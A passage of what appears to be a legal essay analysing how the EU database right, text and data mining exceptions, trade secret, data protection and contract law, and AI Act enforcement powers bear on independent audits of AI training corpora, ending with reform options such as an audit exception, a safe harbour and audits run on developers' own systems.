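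Under Article 7(3) of the European Union's *Directive 96/9/EC* (1996), the maker of a database can license its database right, and a developer that invites an auditor in will normally do so. But Article 7(4) doesn't affect rights in the database's contents, so the developer's consent waives only its own right. Suppose a French developer has copied 900,000 of a property portal's million listings. The developer can let an auditor copy the corpus as a whole, but only the portal can give permission to copy the listings. The portal can't authorise anyone to copy the developer's corpus, even to look for the portal's own listings.

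### Five audits

For each audit, a court would ask whether the auditor extracted or re-utilised any of the database's contents, whether that part was substantial, whether doing so put the investment at risk, and whether an exception applies. The examples below assume that the audit takes place in the EU and that the portal and, where relevant, the developer hold valid rights.

An auditor who searches the corpus on the developer's machines takes the least data, and reading the results is only consultation. But the search software may have to load the whole corpus into working memory, including 90% of the portal's listings. The Directive's definition of extraction covers temporary transfers, and the Directive has no exception for temporary copies. The portal could therefore argue that every full search extracts its database again. Using a ready-made index avoids this problem because the software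 opens only the matching documents. Even if a court accepted the portal's argument, the portal would have to explain how a search on the developer's machines could cost it money.

Some developers may prefer to give the auditor a sample or a full copy of the corpus. A random 0.1% of the corpus would contain about 900 of the portal's listings, or 0.09% of the portal, which is insubstantial unless those listings were unusually expensive to collect or check. A full copy contains 90% of the portal, so the auditor extracts a substantial part by storing it. Giving the listings to one auditor isn't re-utilisation, which means making them available to the public. In *CV-Online*, the Court of Justice of the European Union found that Melons' search engine addressed the public because "anyone at all" could use it. The portal's remaining claim is about the auditor's copy, and the portal again has no obvious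 loss.

A developer is more likely to object if an employee leaks the corpus to an auditor. The developer hasn't consented to that copy, so it could invoke its own database right. To succeed, it would have to show that the copy threatened its investment, for instance because the files might reach a rival that would train on them.

Many of the best-known audits used a publicly downloadable corpus. A builder that offers its corpus for download has normally licensed its own database right. If the licence excluded audits, Article 8(1) would still let lawful users take an insubstantial part for any purpose, and Article 15 would void any contrary contract term. A 0.1% sample, like the one Hong and colleagues took from CommonPool, should fall within Article 8(1).

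The websites in a public corpus may not have licensed anything, and their claims depend on what the corpus contains. LAION-5B contains links and captions but no pictures, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. A stock photo library that spends heavily on checking its captions might still show that they account for a large share of its investment. It would then have to explain how studying the captions reduced its sales of pictures.

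If the developer discloses only a list of web addresses, the auditor has to download the pages again. This is scraping, so the websites can make the same claims against the auditor as they could against a developer. A random sample of the addresses takes a small and roughly equal share of each site's listed pages, but an auditor who wants every page from one medical forum may take a substantial part of the forum. This copying is unlikely to draw visitors away from the sites. The list of addresses can also be a protected database, so its maker could object if the auditor worked through all of it without permission.

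Publication is riskier. A public index that let people search a corpus for their own pages would be very useful, but it would resemble Melons' search engine, which re-utilised whole databases although it displayed only a few details of each job. The index might therefore re-utilise the whole portal even if it displayed only short extracts. The exceptions for text and data mining (TDM) don't help because they cover extraction but not re-utilisation.

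Whether the index infringes the right then depends on harm. If it shows a few words and a link to the portal, the auditor can compare it with Melons' engine, which passed the harm test in Latvia. If it shows current prices from a paid database, it gives away what the database's owner sells. An index that only confirms whether a particular address is in the corpus doesn't give anyone access to the website's contents. Long excerpts in a report are usually safe under the database right too, because 20 listings out of a million are an insubstantial part, but it isn't safe to publish every listing in an appendix.

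The developer's claim is also strongest against a public index. If the index lists every address that remained after filtering, a rival could rebuild much of the corpus without paying to filter it.

| Audit | Developer's case | Websites' case | What no court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search on the developer's machines | None if it agreed | Very weak, because there is no realistic harm | Whether loading a corpus into memory for a search infringes the websites' rights |
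| Sample or full copy | None if it agreed, possible after a leak | Very weak for a sample, weak for a full copy | Whether copying for an audit can harm an investment |
| Download of a public corpus | None if the licence allows it, otherwise weak | Weak | Whether the auditor has lawful access if the builder had no right to publish |
| Fresh collection of listed pages | Weak, and only if the list is protected | Weak, unless the copy replaces a paid subscription | Whether checking pages one at a time is TDM |
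| Public index or long excerpts | Moderate if a rival could rebuild the corpus | Strong for a paid database, weak for brief results with links | How much an index may display |

### Why the harm test favours auditors

An auditor who searches a corpus for passports doesn't offer homes for rent, sell price data or train a competing model, so the audit doesn't take customers from the makers of the copied databases.

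*CV-Online* requires courts to balance the database maker's interests against those of users, which also helps auditors. In their comment for Wolters Kluwer, Husovec and Derclaye discussed socially important reuse with journalists in mind, and an audit that finds abuse images in a public dataset is similar. The comparison is less persuasive for a confidential report that a developer orders for its own use, since the public learns nothing from it. Such a report still poses little risk to the database maker's investment, and that risk is the Court's main criterion.

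The owner of a paid database could argue that the auditor should have bought a subscription. As with training, the unpaid fee alone doesn't show harm unless we assume that the auditor owed it. The amount is also small. The invented price database from the discussion of harm earns €2.3 million a year from subscriptions and bulk feeds, and one €1,000 subscription is about 0.04% of that.

The auditor's case under the harm test is weaker if the audit spreads the data. An auditor might publish the price list as an appendix, or store it so carelessly that others can copy it. A commercial audit firm might keep the prices it finds in its clients' corpora and sell market reports based on them. The firm would then compete with the price database, and describing the original copying as part of an audit would not help it much.

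An audit can also be very expensive for the developer it examines. If it reveals that the French developer copied the portal's listings unlawfully, the developer might have to pay damages, delete the listings and retrain its model. Those costs could exceed what it spent on the corpus, but they result from its own copying, not from the auditor's extraction. The developer would have lost the same money if the auditor had found the listings through a search and copied nothing.

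### Does damage to a reputation count?

A company that sells licences for its corpus could lose customers after an audit finds thousands of passports in it. If enough customers leave, the company won't recover its investment. Recital 42 of the Directive refers broadly to "significant detriment", which a court can evaluate qualitatively as well as quantitatively. The company could add that the auditor couldn't have written the report without copying the corpus.

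Under recital 39, the right is meant to protect against "misappropriation of the results" of an investment. A critic who reports that a corpus contains passports hasn't appropriated anything the maker sells. If lost reputation counted as harm to the investment, the right would protect income that depends on customers not knowing what they are buying. The better view is that a loss counts only if it comes from somebody using the data in place of the maker's database, not from customers learning that the data is bad. If the report is false or discloses secrets, the maker can rely on other laws, which Article 13 preserves.

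The case law doesn't settle whether reputational damage counts. CV-Online argued in Latvia that Melons had damaged its reputation, but the appeal court rejected the argument on the facts, so it didn't need to decide the general question.

The builder of a public corpus might also cite Article 8(2), which forbids lawful users from acts that "unreasonably prejudice" the maker's legitimate interests. Its wording isn't limited to taking a substantial part, so the builder could try to invoke it against an auditor who took only a sample. The auditor can answer that a builder has no legitimate interest in hiding illegal content, and that accurate criticism isn't unreasonable. Courts would have to decide how Article 8(2) applies to less serious findings, such as poor translations.

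### Is an audit scientific research?

The TDM exceptions matter if an audit might harm a maker's investment, or if the auditor doesn't want to depend on proving that it wouldn't. The research exception in Article 3 of the European Union's Copyright Directive is more useful because websites can't opt out of it. To rely on it, an auditor has to show that the audit is TDM for scientific research.

Software that searches for card numbers or compares images with known abuse material easily fits the wording of the TDM definition, because it analyses data automatically to generate information. Auditors also inspect some results by hand, as Hong and colleagues did with CVs. Manual inspection isn't TDM, but it doesn't involve a new extraction if auditors read a copy they have already made lawfully.

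A German case could still cause difficulty for auditors. The photographer who sued LAION argued before Germany's Federal Court of Justice that checking one picture against its caption isn't text and data mining, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer replied, according to Unternehmen-Heute, that the check was a model example of mining because it produced information about whether the picture and text matched. Many audits work in the same way, with software comparing each image separately with a list of known images, possibly billions of times. If a court considered each comparison separately, an auditor could lose both exceptions. That would be odd, because almost any large analysis consists of small steps.

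The court heard the case on 3 September 2026. Its decision is due on 17 December (Zeitgeistish, *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026). The judges appeared ready to send questions to the Court of Justice, including about the research exception (Preiss, *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, 2026), so auditors may have to wait much longer for an answer.

EU law has no definition of scientific research. Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?* collects clues to its meaning from several laws. In the Database Directive, the term covers both the natural and human sciences, while other laws refer to ethical standards. A recital of the Data Governance Act, a 2022 EU law on data sharing, excludes research that a company carries out to develop or improve products or services. That recital doesn't govern copyright, but by analogy it would count against treating a confidential audit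 as scientific research if the audit's only purpose is to improve the client's model.

The Hamburg Higher Regional Court's judgment on LAION is more encouraging. According to its press release (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025), the court held that creating the dataset was applied research because it was methodical, verifiable and directed at gaining knowledge later. Audits like those by Thiel and by Hong and colleagues meet this standard at least as well, because they tested a clear question, explained their methods and published results that others could check. An audit is harder to call verifiable research if the client keeps the methods and findings secret.

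Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) adds that LAION did not need its own research objectives, because it made the dataset available to scientists free of charge. This could help an organisation that only prepares a searchable copy of a corpus for other auditors. The organisation could still share the copy only within a limited group, since Article 3 doesn't permit publication.

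In a package called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission has proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. The definition would include some commercial research. Members of the European Parliament have submitted 22 amendments. One group wants to state that testing and validating AI systems can be a topic of scientific research, while a Socialist amendment would separate research from commercial monetisation. A definition in privacy law wouldn't automatically apply to the Copyright Directive, but judges might use it as a guide.

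### Who is a research organisation?

Article 2(1) of the Copyright Directive covers universities, research institutes and any other entity whose primary goal is research and which meets the conditions on profits or public mission. The definition doesn't require the entity to be based in the EU.

A university is the safest choice. Its audit team doesn't have to prove that auditing is the university's primary goal, because the definition applies to the whole organisation. Each audit still has to be scientific research.

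A non-profit evaluator may qualify as "any other entity", but it has to show that research is its primary goal. Lexxion's *Research Organisations, their Primary Objectives and their Shareholders* describes a judgment on a similar definition in the EU's rules on state subsidies, in which the Court of Justice called an organisation's primary goal the key criterion. An evaluator has a good case if it mainly studies AI systems and publishes its methods and findings, and a weaker one if it mainly certifies products for paying clients, even if it makes no profit.

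A commercial audit firm that pays its profits to shareholders normally doesn't qualify as a research organisation. It might if research is its primary goal and a member state has recognised its public interest mission. Quintais (2025), in *What Is a 'Research Organisation' and Why It Matters*, notes that national laws, public funding or public contracts can reflect such a mission. A government contract to study training data could therefore help a specialised research company qualify, but an ordinary accountancy firm with the same contract still wouldn't.

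The firm could also carry out the TDM for a university, as recital 11 allows. The university would have to be conducting real research, not just lending its name to the firm's commercial service. The firm couldn't keep the corpus afterwards for its other clients without another legal basis.

Taking money from the developer it audits doesn't automatically exclude an auditor from Article 3. Company funding takes an auditor outside the definition of a research organisation only if the company has decisive influence over it and also gets preferential access to the results. According to Wolters Kluwer's *German Regional Court Landgericht of Hamburg paves the way*, the first court in the LAION case decided whether the research was non-commercial by looking at the activity itself, not at how the institution was funded. Quintais adds that some LAION members did paid work for AI companies, but the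 court didn't attribute the companies' activities to LAION.

Suppose an AI company gives a non-profit evaluator a grant and sees its report two weeks before publication. Despite this early access, the evaluator probably keeps its status because the company doesn't control it. If the company appoints most of the board and gets the results first, the evaluator loses that status. A contract that lets the company veto one report is harder to classify. METR accepted such a term when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. The veto gives the company control over that report, whereas the definition refers to influence over the organisation, and Recital 12 gives shareholders and members as examples of those who may have it. But if the evaluator gets 90% of its income from one company and can't publish anything without that company's approval, a court might reasonably find decisive influence.

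An auditor can pass this legal test without being independent in the ordinary sense. A grant can make an auditor reluctant to publish bad news even if the funder has no decisive influence over it.

Member states may also apply the definition differently. Quintais warns that its complexity could allow national laws to vary, and wants courts to interpret it the same way throughout the EU. German law, as reproduced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to hear landmark AI training copyright case* (2026), refers to institutions that "pursue non-commercial purposes", a phrase that isn't in Article 2(1) of the Directive. An evaluator that works in several countries should check its status in each one where it copies data.

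### When must an auditor respect opt-outs?

Rightholders' opt-outs from text and data mining bind an auditor that relies on Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, but not one that qualifies under Article 3. An auditor doesn't need Article 4 to avoid infringing the database right if it takes only an insubstantial part of the database or doesn't put the maker's investment at risk.

If a website opted out after the developer copied it but before a commercial audit firm received the corpus, the firm can't rely on Article 4 for that site's pages, at least on the stricter reading.

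An audit that checks whether a developer has respected opt-outs is particularly difficult, because the auditor needs to examine exactly the pages that Article 4 doesn't cover. A website owner who complained about the developer will probably give permission for their own pages, but the auditor can't ask millions of others. Searching a list of page addresses is a better method, because the auditor can compare them with old opt-out records without copying the pages.

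A European builder could also publish its corpus and opt out of text and data mining. A commercial audit firm then couldn't rely on Article 4 against the builder's database right, but a university could still use Article 3. The builder would still have to show that the firm's copy put its investment at risk.

Both exceptions require lawful access. Cornelißen reports that, in Advocate General Szpunar's view, this requirement rules out shadow libraries of pirated books. Szpunar had developers in mind, but a website or publisher might use the same argument against an auditor who receives a corpus full of pirated books. Audits that look for illegal copying would then have the least protection. The auditor could reply that it got the files from the developer, with permission, and not from a pirate site. That reply has some force, but the developer can't give lawful access to works it had no right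 to copy.

An auditor who lacks an exception can still win a database right case on the ground that the audit does no harm. Copyright has no equivalent harm test, so pirated books in the training data are a bigger problem for the auditor under copyright. Searching the files on the developer's machines reduces this problem because the auditor doesn't take away a separate copy.

### What the older exceptions add

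Article 9 of the Database Directive, which predates the TDM rules, lets member states choose whether to adopt certain exceptions. These apply only to lawful users of databases that the maker has made available to the public. Sganga notes that the narrow scope of the Directive's exceptions has attracted heavy criticism.

Article 9(b) permits extraction for scientific research or for illustration in teaching, provided the user indicates the source and takes only as much as the non-commercial purpose justifies. This could help a freelance researcher, who can't use Article 3 without a research organisation. It also covers research done by hand, since it doesn't require TDM. It doesn't mention opt-outs, so it is more useful than Article 4 when a website has reserved its rights.

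Article 9(b)'s requirement to indicate the source may be difficult to meet. If a developer has removed duplicates and web addresses from its corpus, the auditor may not know which site a text came from. The article also doesn't specify where the user must indicate the source. If it must appear in the published report, an audit of private data could direct readers to passports the auditor found. A sensible court would accept a confidential record of the addresses, but the article doesn't explicitly allow this.

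Article 9(c) covers public security and administrative or judicial procedures. It permits re-utilisation as well as extraction, so it is the only one of these exceptions that could cover making a substantial part available to the public. A court-appointed expert who copies a public corpus to check whether it contains a claimant's database fits the wording well. So does a contractor that examines a dataset for a regulator's formal investigation.

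An auditor who starts work on their own initiative has a weaker argument. They might say they are collecting evidence for a future complaint, but no administrative or judicial procedure exists yet. An auditor who searches the training data for biological weapons instructions could rely on public security instead. Nothing in Article 9(c) limits it to public authorities, although a court may hesitate to let private people decide what public security requires.

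Article 9 applies only to publicly available databases, so it helps auditors least with private corpora, which outsiders know least about. If a developer holds a database right in a corpus it keeps private, Article 9 doesn't limit that right. It might still limit the rights in the public websites whose contents are in the corpus, but only if the auditor counts as a lawful user of those websites. An auditor who got a website's contents from the developer and never visited the site may not count as one.

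Article 6(2)(c) allows an exception to the copyright in a database for the same official purposes, but unlike the exception to the database right, it doesn't require the database to be public. On a literal reading, a developer might therefore be able to object to an expert's copy under its database right but not under a copyright in the same corpus. The harm test should prevent this in most cases, because a court can require the expert to keep the copy secure. A regulator's power to demand the data has to come from another law.

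### Does the right discourage audits?

The best argument that the right would block an independent audit starts with the uncertainty that Bernier and colleagues describe. This uncertainty makes people who combine many datasets cautious because of "real or imagined risks". An auditor of Common Crawl's August 2026 archive would have to find out which of its 40.2 million hosts have European makers, what share of each database the archive contains, and how a copy might affect each maker's income.

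The harm test protects an auditor who is willing to go to court, but a university's lawyer can't use it to be sure in advance that every one of 40.2 million claims will fail. Winning can also take years. Melons won its case for good more than five years after its first defeat. A small non-profit might cancel an audit to avoid such a dispute even if it expected to win. The public would never hear about that decision, so the small number of lawsuits doesn't prove that the right has no effect. *Readjusting the EU's Regulation of Text and Data Mining* (Manteghi, 2025) describes a wider fear that broad copyright and database protection will restrict TDM.

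However, it is hard to identify anyone who would want to bring such a claim against an auditor. A website whose database a developer has copied usually gains from an audit, because the audit may supply the evidence it needs against the developer. Suing the auditor would also cost the website money, even though the auditor hasn't taken its customers. An American developer normally has no database right to enforce. Copying done entirely on American servers is probably outside the right too, which helps auditors such as Stanford's researchers.

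Bernier and colleagues cite a distinction from Eisenberg's work on property rights in biomedical research. Rights discourage the use of public material less when the rightholder must act against the user than when researchers must first apply for access. This supports the view that the database right hardly matters for public corpora. An auditor can download LAION's dataset today, and anyone who objected would have to find the auditor, prove a substantial investment and show harm.

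The second argument is more convincing for most audits that keep their copies private. The uncertainty is a serious concern mainly for European auditors who collect pages again, publish an index or examine databases that charge for access. They can reduce the risk by working with a university, taking random samples and publishing counts instead of entries. They can't use any of these methods on a closed corpus unless the developer cooperates.

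## Which other rules decide whether auditors get in?

A developer can refuse to share a private corpus with auditors, and no EU law gives private auditors a general right to see one. Trade secret law, data protection law and contracts can restrict auditors who already have the data. Public authorities have stronger powers, but most of those powers cover the finished model or documents about its training data.

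### Trade secrets

Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if it isn't generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A corpus can qualify even if it consists entirely of public web pages, because the directive also covers the precise way someone has assembled the parts. A rival could download the same pages but wouldn't know which ones the developer kept or in what proportions it mixed them.

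An American developer that can't hold the database right may still have a trade secret claim over a leaked corpus. It doesn't have to prove a substantial investment, and the protection lasts as long as the corpus stays secret. An auditor who gets the corpus from an employee could be liable if the auditor knew, or should have known, that the employee had no right to share it.

Article 5 of the directive makes an exception for people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. Suppose an employee finds thousands of passports in a corpus and shows an auditor a few redacted examples. The exception fits well if the developer was keeping the passports unlawfully. It fits less well if the employee hands over the whole corpus so that the auditor can look for problems, because nobody knows yet whether there is wrongdoing to reveal. The developer does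 not have to open its servers in either case.

Developers may also claim too much as secret. According to the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), by its legal affairs committee, mere information about which third-party content a company used is not a trade secret. This is a political position, not a rule, and the report also calls for "due account" to be taken of trade secrets. A sensible limit on secrecy would depend on how much the information reveals. A portal can't work out a developer's methods from learning that its own listings are in a corpus, but a full list of sources and their proportions would reveal much of those methods.

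### Data protection

A large web corpus almost certainly contains personal data, so giving an auditor a copy needs a legal basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Auditors can rely on a legitimate interest if people's rights don't outweigh it. Searching for stolen passports, for example, benefits the people they belong to. The rules are stricter for special categories of data, such as information about health, religion or sexual orientation. Research can justify using such data only on the basis of a further EU or national law.

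The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, lets companies that provide or deploy AI use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. One condition is that the data are not "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". A developer can therefore use this rule to check its own corpus for bias, but apparently not to let an independent auditor check it.

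However, data protection law can also give public authorities access to some training data. Article 58 of the GDPR lets national data protection authorities audit a company and obtain all the personal data they need from it, which can include data in a training corpus. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reports that the Italian authority began investigating ChatGPT's collection and processing of personal data in March 2023.

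Individuals have a narrower right under Article 15 to ask a developer whether it is processing data about them and to request a copy. This is the closest thing to a private right to inspect a corpus, but it covers only the person's own data. The developer may also reply that it can't identify one person among billions of documents.

### Contracts and the Ryanair case

PR Aviation ran a website where people could compare low-cost flight prices and book a flight for a commission. It collected some of its data automatically from Ryanair's website. Visitors there had to tick a box accepting terms that banned commercial scraping without a written licence. Ryanair sued for infringement of its rights in the data and for breach of the terms.

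The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected both claims. It held that Ryanair had not shown a substantial investment and that PR Aviation had made only normal use of the data. It also held that the ban on commercial use made no difference, because Dutch law, following the Database Directive, protected lawful users against such terms.

In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the Directive's limits on contract terms don't cover databases without copyright or database-right protection, so national law governs the terms for those databases. PR Aviation objected that this would make legal protection less attractive, since owners of protected databases would have less freedom to restrict their users. The Court replied that these owners get their right automatically, without formalities or a prior contract.

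The reply explains why a company would still want the right, but the result is odd for auditors. Suppose an auditor wants to compare a training corpus with a hundred pages from a European property portal and a hundred from an American job board. The portal can't use its terms to stop a lawful user from copying a hundred listings, because they are an insubstantial part of its database. The job board has no database right. If it also has no copyright in the database, its terms may forbid copying even one page.

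The same applies to a published corpus. An American builder could make everyone who downloads its corpus promise not to search it for personal data, and the Directive wouldn't void that promise if the collection has no copyright as a database. But a French builder that holds the database right couldn't stop lawful users from taking a random 0.1% of its corpus and searching that.

Contracts bind only the people who agree to them, so an auditor who gets a copy from somebody else may not be bound by the builder's terms. Research organisations are also better protected, because the Copyright Directive makes terms that prevent text and data mining (TDM) for scientific research unenforceable. A company might try to extend the *Ryanair* reasoning and argue that this rule doesn't apply to material that no copyright or database right covers, such as a bare list of prices. That argument is much weaker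 for a typical web corpus, because most of its pages have their own copyright.

### What developers must publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The duty also covers models released under open-source licences. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

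The summary has to follow a template that the Commission published in July 2025. It asks for these details about the data:

- the amount of each type, in broad ranges (the highest for text is more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words)
- the names of large public datasets, and a general description of the others
- whether the provider licensed data commercially, and a general description of other private datasets
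- the crawlers it used, the period of crawling and the kinds of site they visited
- the top 10% of the domain names it scraped, by amount of content
- whether it used its customers' data or synthetic data
- what it did to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content.

If a developer scraped a million domains, it has to name 100,000 of them. A small recipe site is likely to be among the other 900,000. Small companies have to name only the top 5% of domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. The list covers only domains crawled by the developer or on its behalf. A developer that used Common Crawl's archives can name Common Crawl instead, and site owners then have to consult the archive's index.

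The list doesn't show how many of a listed site's pages the developer copied or whether they remained after filtering. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, points out that rightholders can't inspect a corpus independently, so the summary is their only routine source of information. Kochetkov thinks its level of detail suits regulators better than the people who might act on it. The summary is mainly useful to auditors for identifying public datasets that they can examine themselves.

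### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission's AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can request information, obtain access to models and require changes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the office also enforces the duty to publish a summary.

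Article 91 lets the Commission request a provider's technical documentation, which must explain how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned its training data. The Commission can also request "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to the wording reproduced in RGPD's *Power to request documentation and information*.

The article doesn't mention the corpus. A complete list of domains or the records of a filter would clearly count as information. The office could also argue that it needs a sample of documents to check whether a provider has respected opt-outs. A demand for a full copy of the corpus would be harder to justify, because a search on the provider's machines could usually answer the same question.

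The office has started using this power. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 and takes them as a sign that it expects providers to have their documentation ready. The office also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, so an employee who knows of a problem in a corpus can report it without going to an outside auditor.

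Under **Article 92**, the Commission can evaluate a model if the information it received under Article 91 was insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models). It can appoint independent experts to do this work.

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the access a provider may have to give includes the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that hosts the model, up to the level of access the provider's own employees have. The European Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

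The list doesn't mention training data, but it is open-ended, so the Commission could argue that employee-level access includes any data its evaluators need. However, the power is to request access to the model, and a corpus is more naturally seen as something used to make a model than as part of it. Article 91 therefore seems the better basis for requesting training data.

The experts can come from outside the civil service. The Commission can choose them through an open call, and must consider any contracts they had with AI providers in at least the previous twelve months. An evaluator that a developer recently paid might therefore struggle to be appointed. Appointed experts get access only for the Commission's evaluation, not for their own projects.

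Under the confidentiality rules in Article 78, the Commission and its experts must protect trade secrets and intellectual property. They can request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules answer a developer's objection that an evaluation would expose its methods, but they also mean the public may learn little about what the experts found.

The 2026 amending regulation left Articles 53, 78, 91 and 92 unchanged but added Article 75a, which gives the AI Office wider powers over certain AI systems. These are mainly products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. According to Digital Policy Alert, a website that tracks digital laws, these powers have also applied since 2 August 2026.

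Under Article 75a, the office can inspect a company remotely or on its premises in the EU, and can examine and copy relevant data. It can also order the company to preserve data and appoint outside auditors. The office can use these powers to examine a corpus if the contents are relevant to whether the product complies with the AI Act.

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material if the provider hasn't taken adequate precautions. Recital 12 of the amending regulation lists data cleaning as one possible precaution, so an office that suspected a breach could have good reason to look for such images in the training data. However, it can use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act. If its auditors also found a million listings from a property portal, they couldn't give the portal a list of them to use in a database-right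 claim.

Article 75a also refers to Article 74(12), an existing provision that lets authorities obtain full access to the training data of high-risk AI systems, such as some recruitment or credit-scoring tools. This is the AI Act's clearest route to a corpus. But the main duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. It is also uncertain whether the data used to develop a recruitment tool includes the entire corpus of the general-purpose model it is built on.

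The office may not be able to use these powers often. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, says the new enforcement team has 38 people.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The safety chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to have independent external evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules when testing a model and publishing their findings.

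The chapter is mainly about testing models. It includes relevant training data in the information that evaluation teams should receive where appropriate, but doesn't entitle them to a full copy. The company also chooses its evaluators, so auditors whom no company picks get no access through it.

Kyrychenko and colleagues object that, under the code, the AI Office has to trust what developers write about their data filtering and checks it only after somebody reports or detects an infringement. This is somewhat overstated, because the office can now ask questions on its own initiative. But the developer still writes the answers, and somebody has to look at the data to find out whether they are correct.

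### Researchers and large platforms

The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, comes closer to giving outsiders a right of access. Article 40 applies to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which assesses the project and can require the company to provide data.

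The researcher must belong to a research organisation as defined in the Copyright Directive, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish the results free of charge. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. A company can object that the request would expose trade secrets, but it must then propose another way to provide suitable data.

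Recital 96 mentions training data as something regulators may need when they examine systems that moderate or recommend content. A researcher studying a designated search engine's AI answers could argue that its training data is relevant too. But Article 40 doesn't cover AI developers as such, and a commercial audit firm can't use it. In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

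| Rule | Who can use it | Does it reach the corpus? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, public summary | Anyone | No |
| AI Act, Article 91 | Commission | Perhaps samples and search results |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Commission and its experts | Not expressly |
| AI Act, Article 75a | AI Office and its auditors | Yes, if relevant to a product's compliance |
| GDPR, Article 58 | Data protection authorities | Yes, for personal data |
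| GDPR, Article 15 | Any individual | Only that person's own data |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Approved researchers, through a regulator | Possibly, for designated services |

### An audit exception or a ban

Lawmakers could add an exception to the database right that lets auditors extract whatever they need. It could cover commercial audit firms as well as universities, and apply despite opt-outs and contracts. The exception would mainly help European auditors who collect pages again or publish an index, if it also permitted limited re-utilisation.

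The harm test already protects most other audits, though, so the exception might change little. It wouldn't cover copyright in the pages unless lawmakers changed copyright law too. They would also have to define an audit carefully, or a competitor could copy a price database and claim to be auditing it.

A simpler option is to prohibit using the right to block audits, so that auditors wouldn't have to meet the conditions of an exception. The Data Act and the Open Data Directive already limit the right for some other kinds of data. A ban covering only the developer's right in its own corpus would be easy to justify, since a company that trains a public model has little reason to use this right to avoid scrutiny. But it would change little, because most leading developers are American. Extending the ban to websites' rights would take a remedy away from companies that had no part in training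 the model, even when an auditor carelessly leaks their data.

### A legal safe harbour

A safe harbour would protect auditors who follow certain rules from copyright, contract, trade secret and other legal claims. They might have to store data securely, publish no personal details and warn the dataset's builder before announcing serious findings. The last rule would address LAION's complaint that it learned about abuse images in its dataset from journalists.

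A safe harbour for auditors would be more useful than a change to the database right alone, because that right is rarely the auditor's main legal problem. The Code of Practice's promise not to retaliate is a limited safe harbour. But a developer can't waive the claims of the websites it copied or of the people whose documents are in the corpus, so a full safe harbour would need legislation.

Lawmakers would have to decide who qualifies for a safe harbour. If anyone could claim it, dishonest people might use it to obtain private data. If a regulator had to approve each auditor, a small group of critics might never get approval. A safe harbour protects auditors only once they have the data, so developers could still refuse to provide it.

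### Audits inside the developer's systems

A developer could let auditors work on its own machines. They would run searches and read samples there, but take away only counts and conclusions. This avoids most of the problems with copying and makes trade secrets and personal data easier to protect. The Commission's rules on model evaluations are a useful template, because they require access without technical constraints that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

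The developer controls what the auditor sees, so it might leave out an embarrassing dataset or provide a search tool that misses things. To reduce this suspicion, it could hash every file at the time of training and deposit the hashes with a regulator. An auditor could then confirm that nobody had changed the files since, but not that the developer had used no other data to train the model. A restricted search tool may also not be good enough, because Kyrychenko and colleagues list how to find problematic data without full or direct access as an open technical question.

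The auditor would also need to be free to publish without a veto like the one METR accepted when it reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report. Developers are unlikely to give up such control voluntarily, so a legal duty to admit qualified auditors, with a regulator to settle disputes about secrecy, would do more to open closed corpora to audits than any change to the database right. This duty would also cost money, and a small developer might reasonably object to paying for repeated inspections.

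The Parliament's legal affairs committee wants developers to provide an itemised list of the copyrighted content they used, possibly through the EU's intellectual property office. If a developer didn't, courts would presume that it had used a claimant's work unless the developer proved otherwise. This could help rightholders who can't get access to a training corpus. But such a list would be enormous, the proposal doesn't clearly cover the database right, and a presumption about copying wouldn't reveal abuse images or planted documents.

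### Reform or repeal of the right

The Commission considered more drastic changes long before AI training became an issue. Its first evaluation of the Directive, in 2005, listed four options: repeal the whole Directive, withdraw only the database right, amend the right, or change nothing. The Commission chose to change nothing and kept to that choice after its 2018 evaluation. Bernier and colleagues recommend repeal.

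The economic case for repeal is reasonable, since the Commission itself found no proven effect on database production. Repeal would also remove the uncertainty that can discourage auditors. But companies have invested in databases expecting protection, so lawmakers would probably need a long transition period. After repeal, the owner of a price database without copyright would have to rely on contracts, passwords and national laws on unfair competition.

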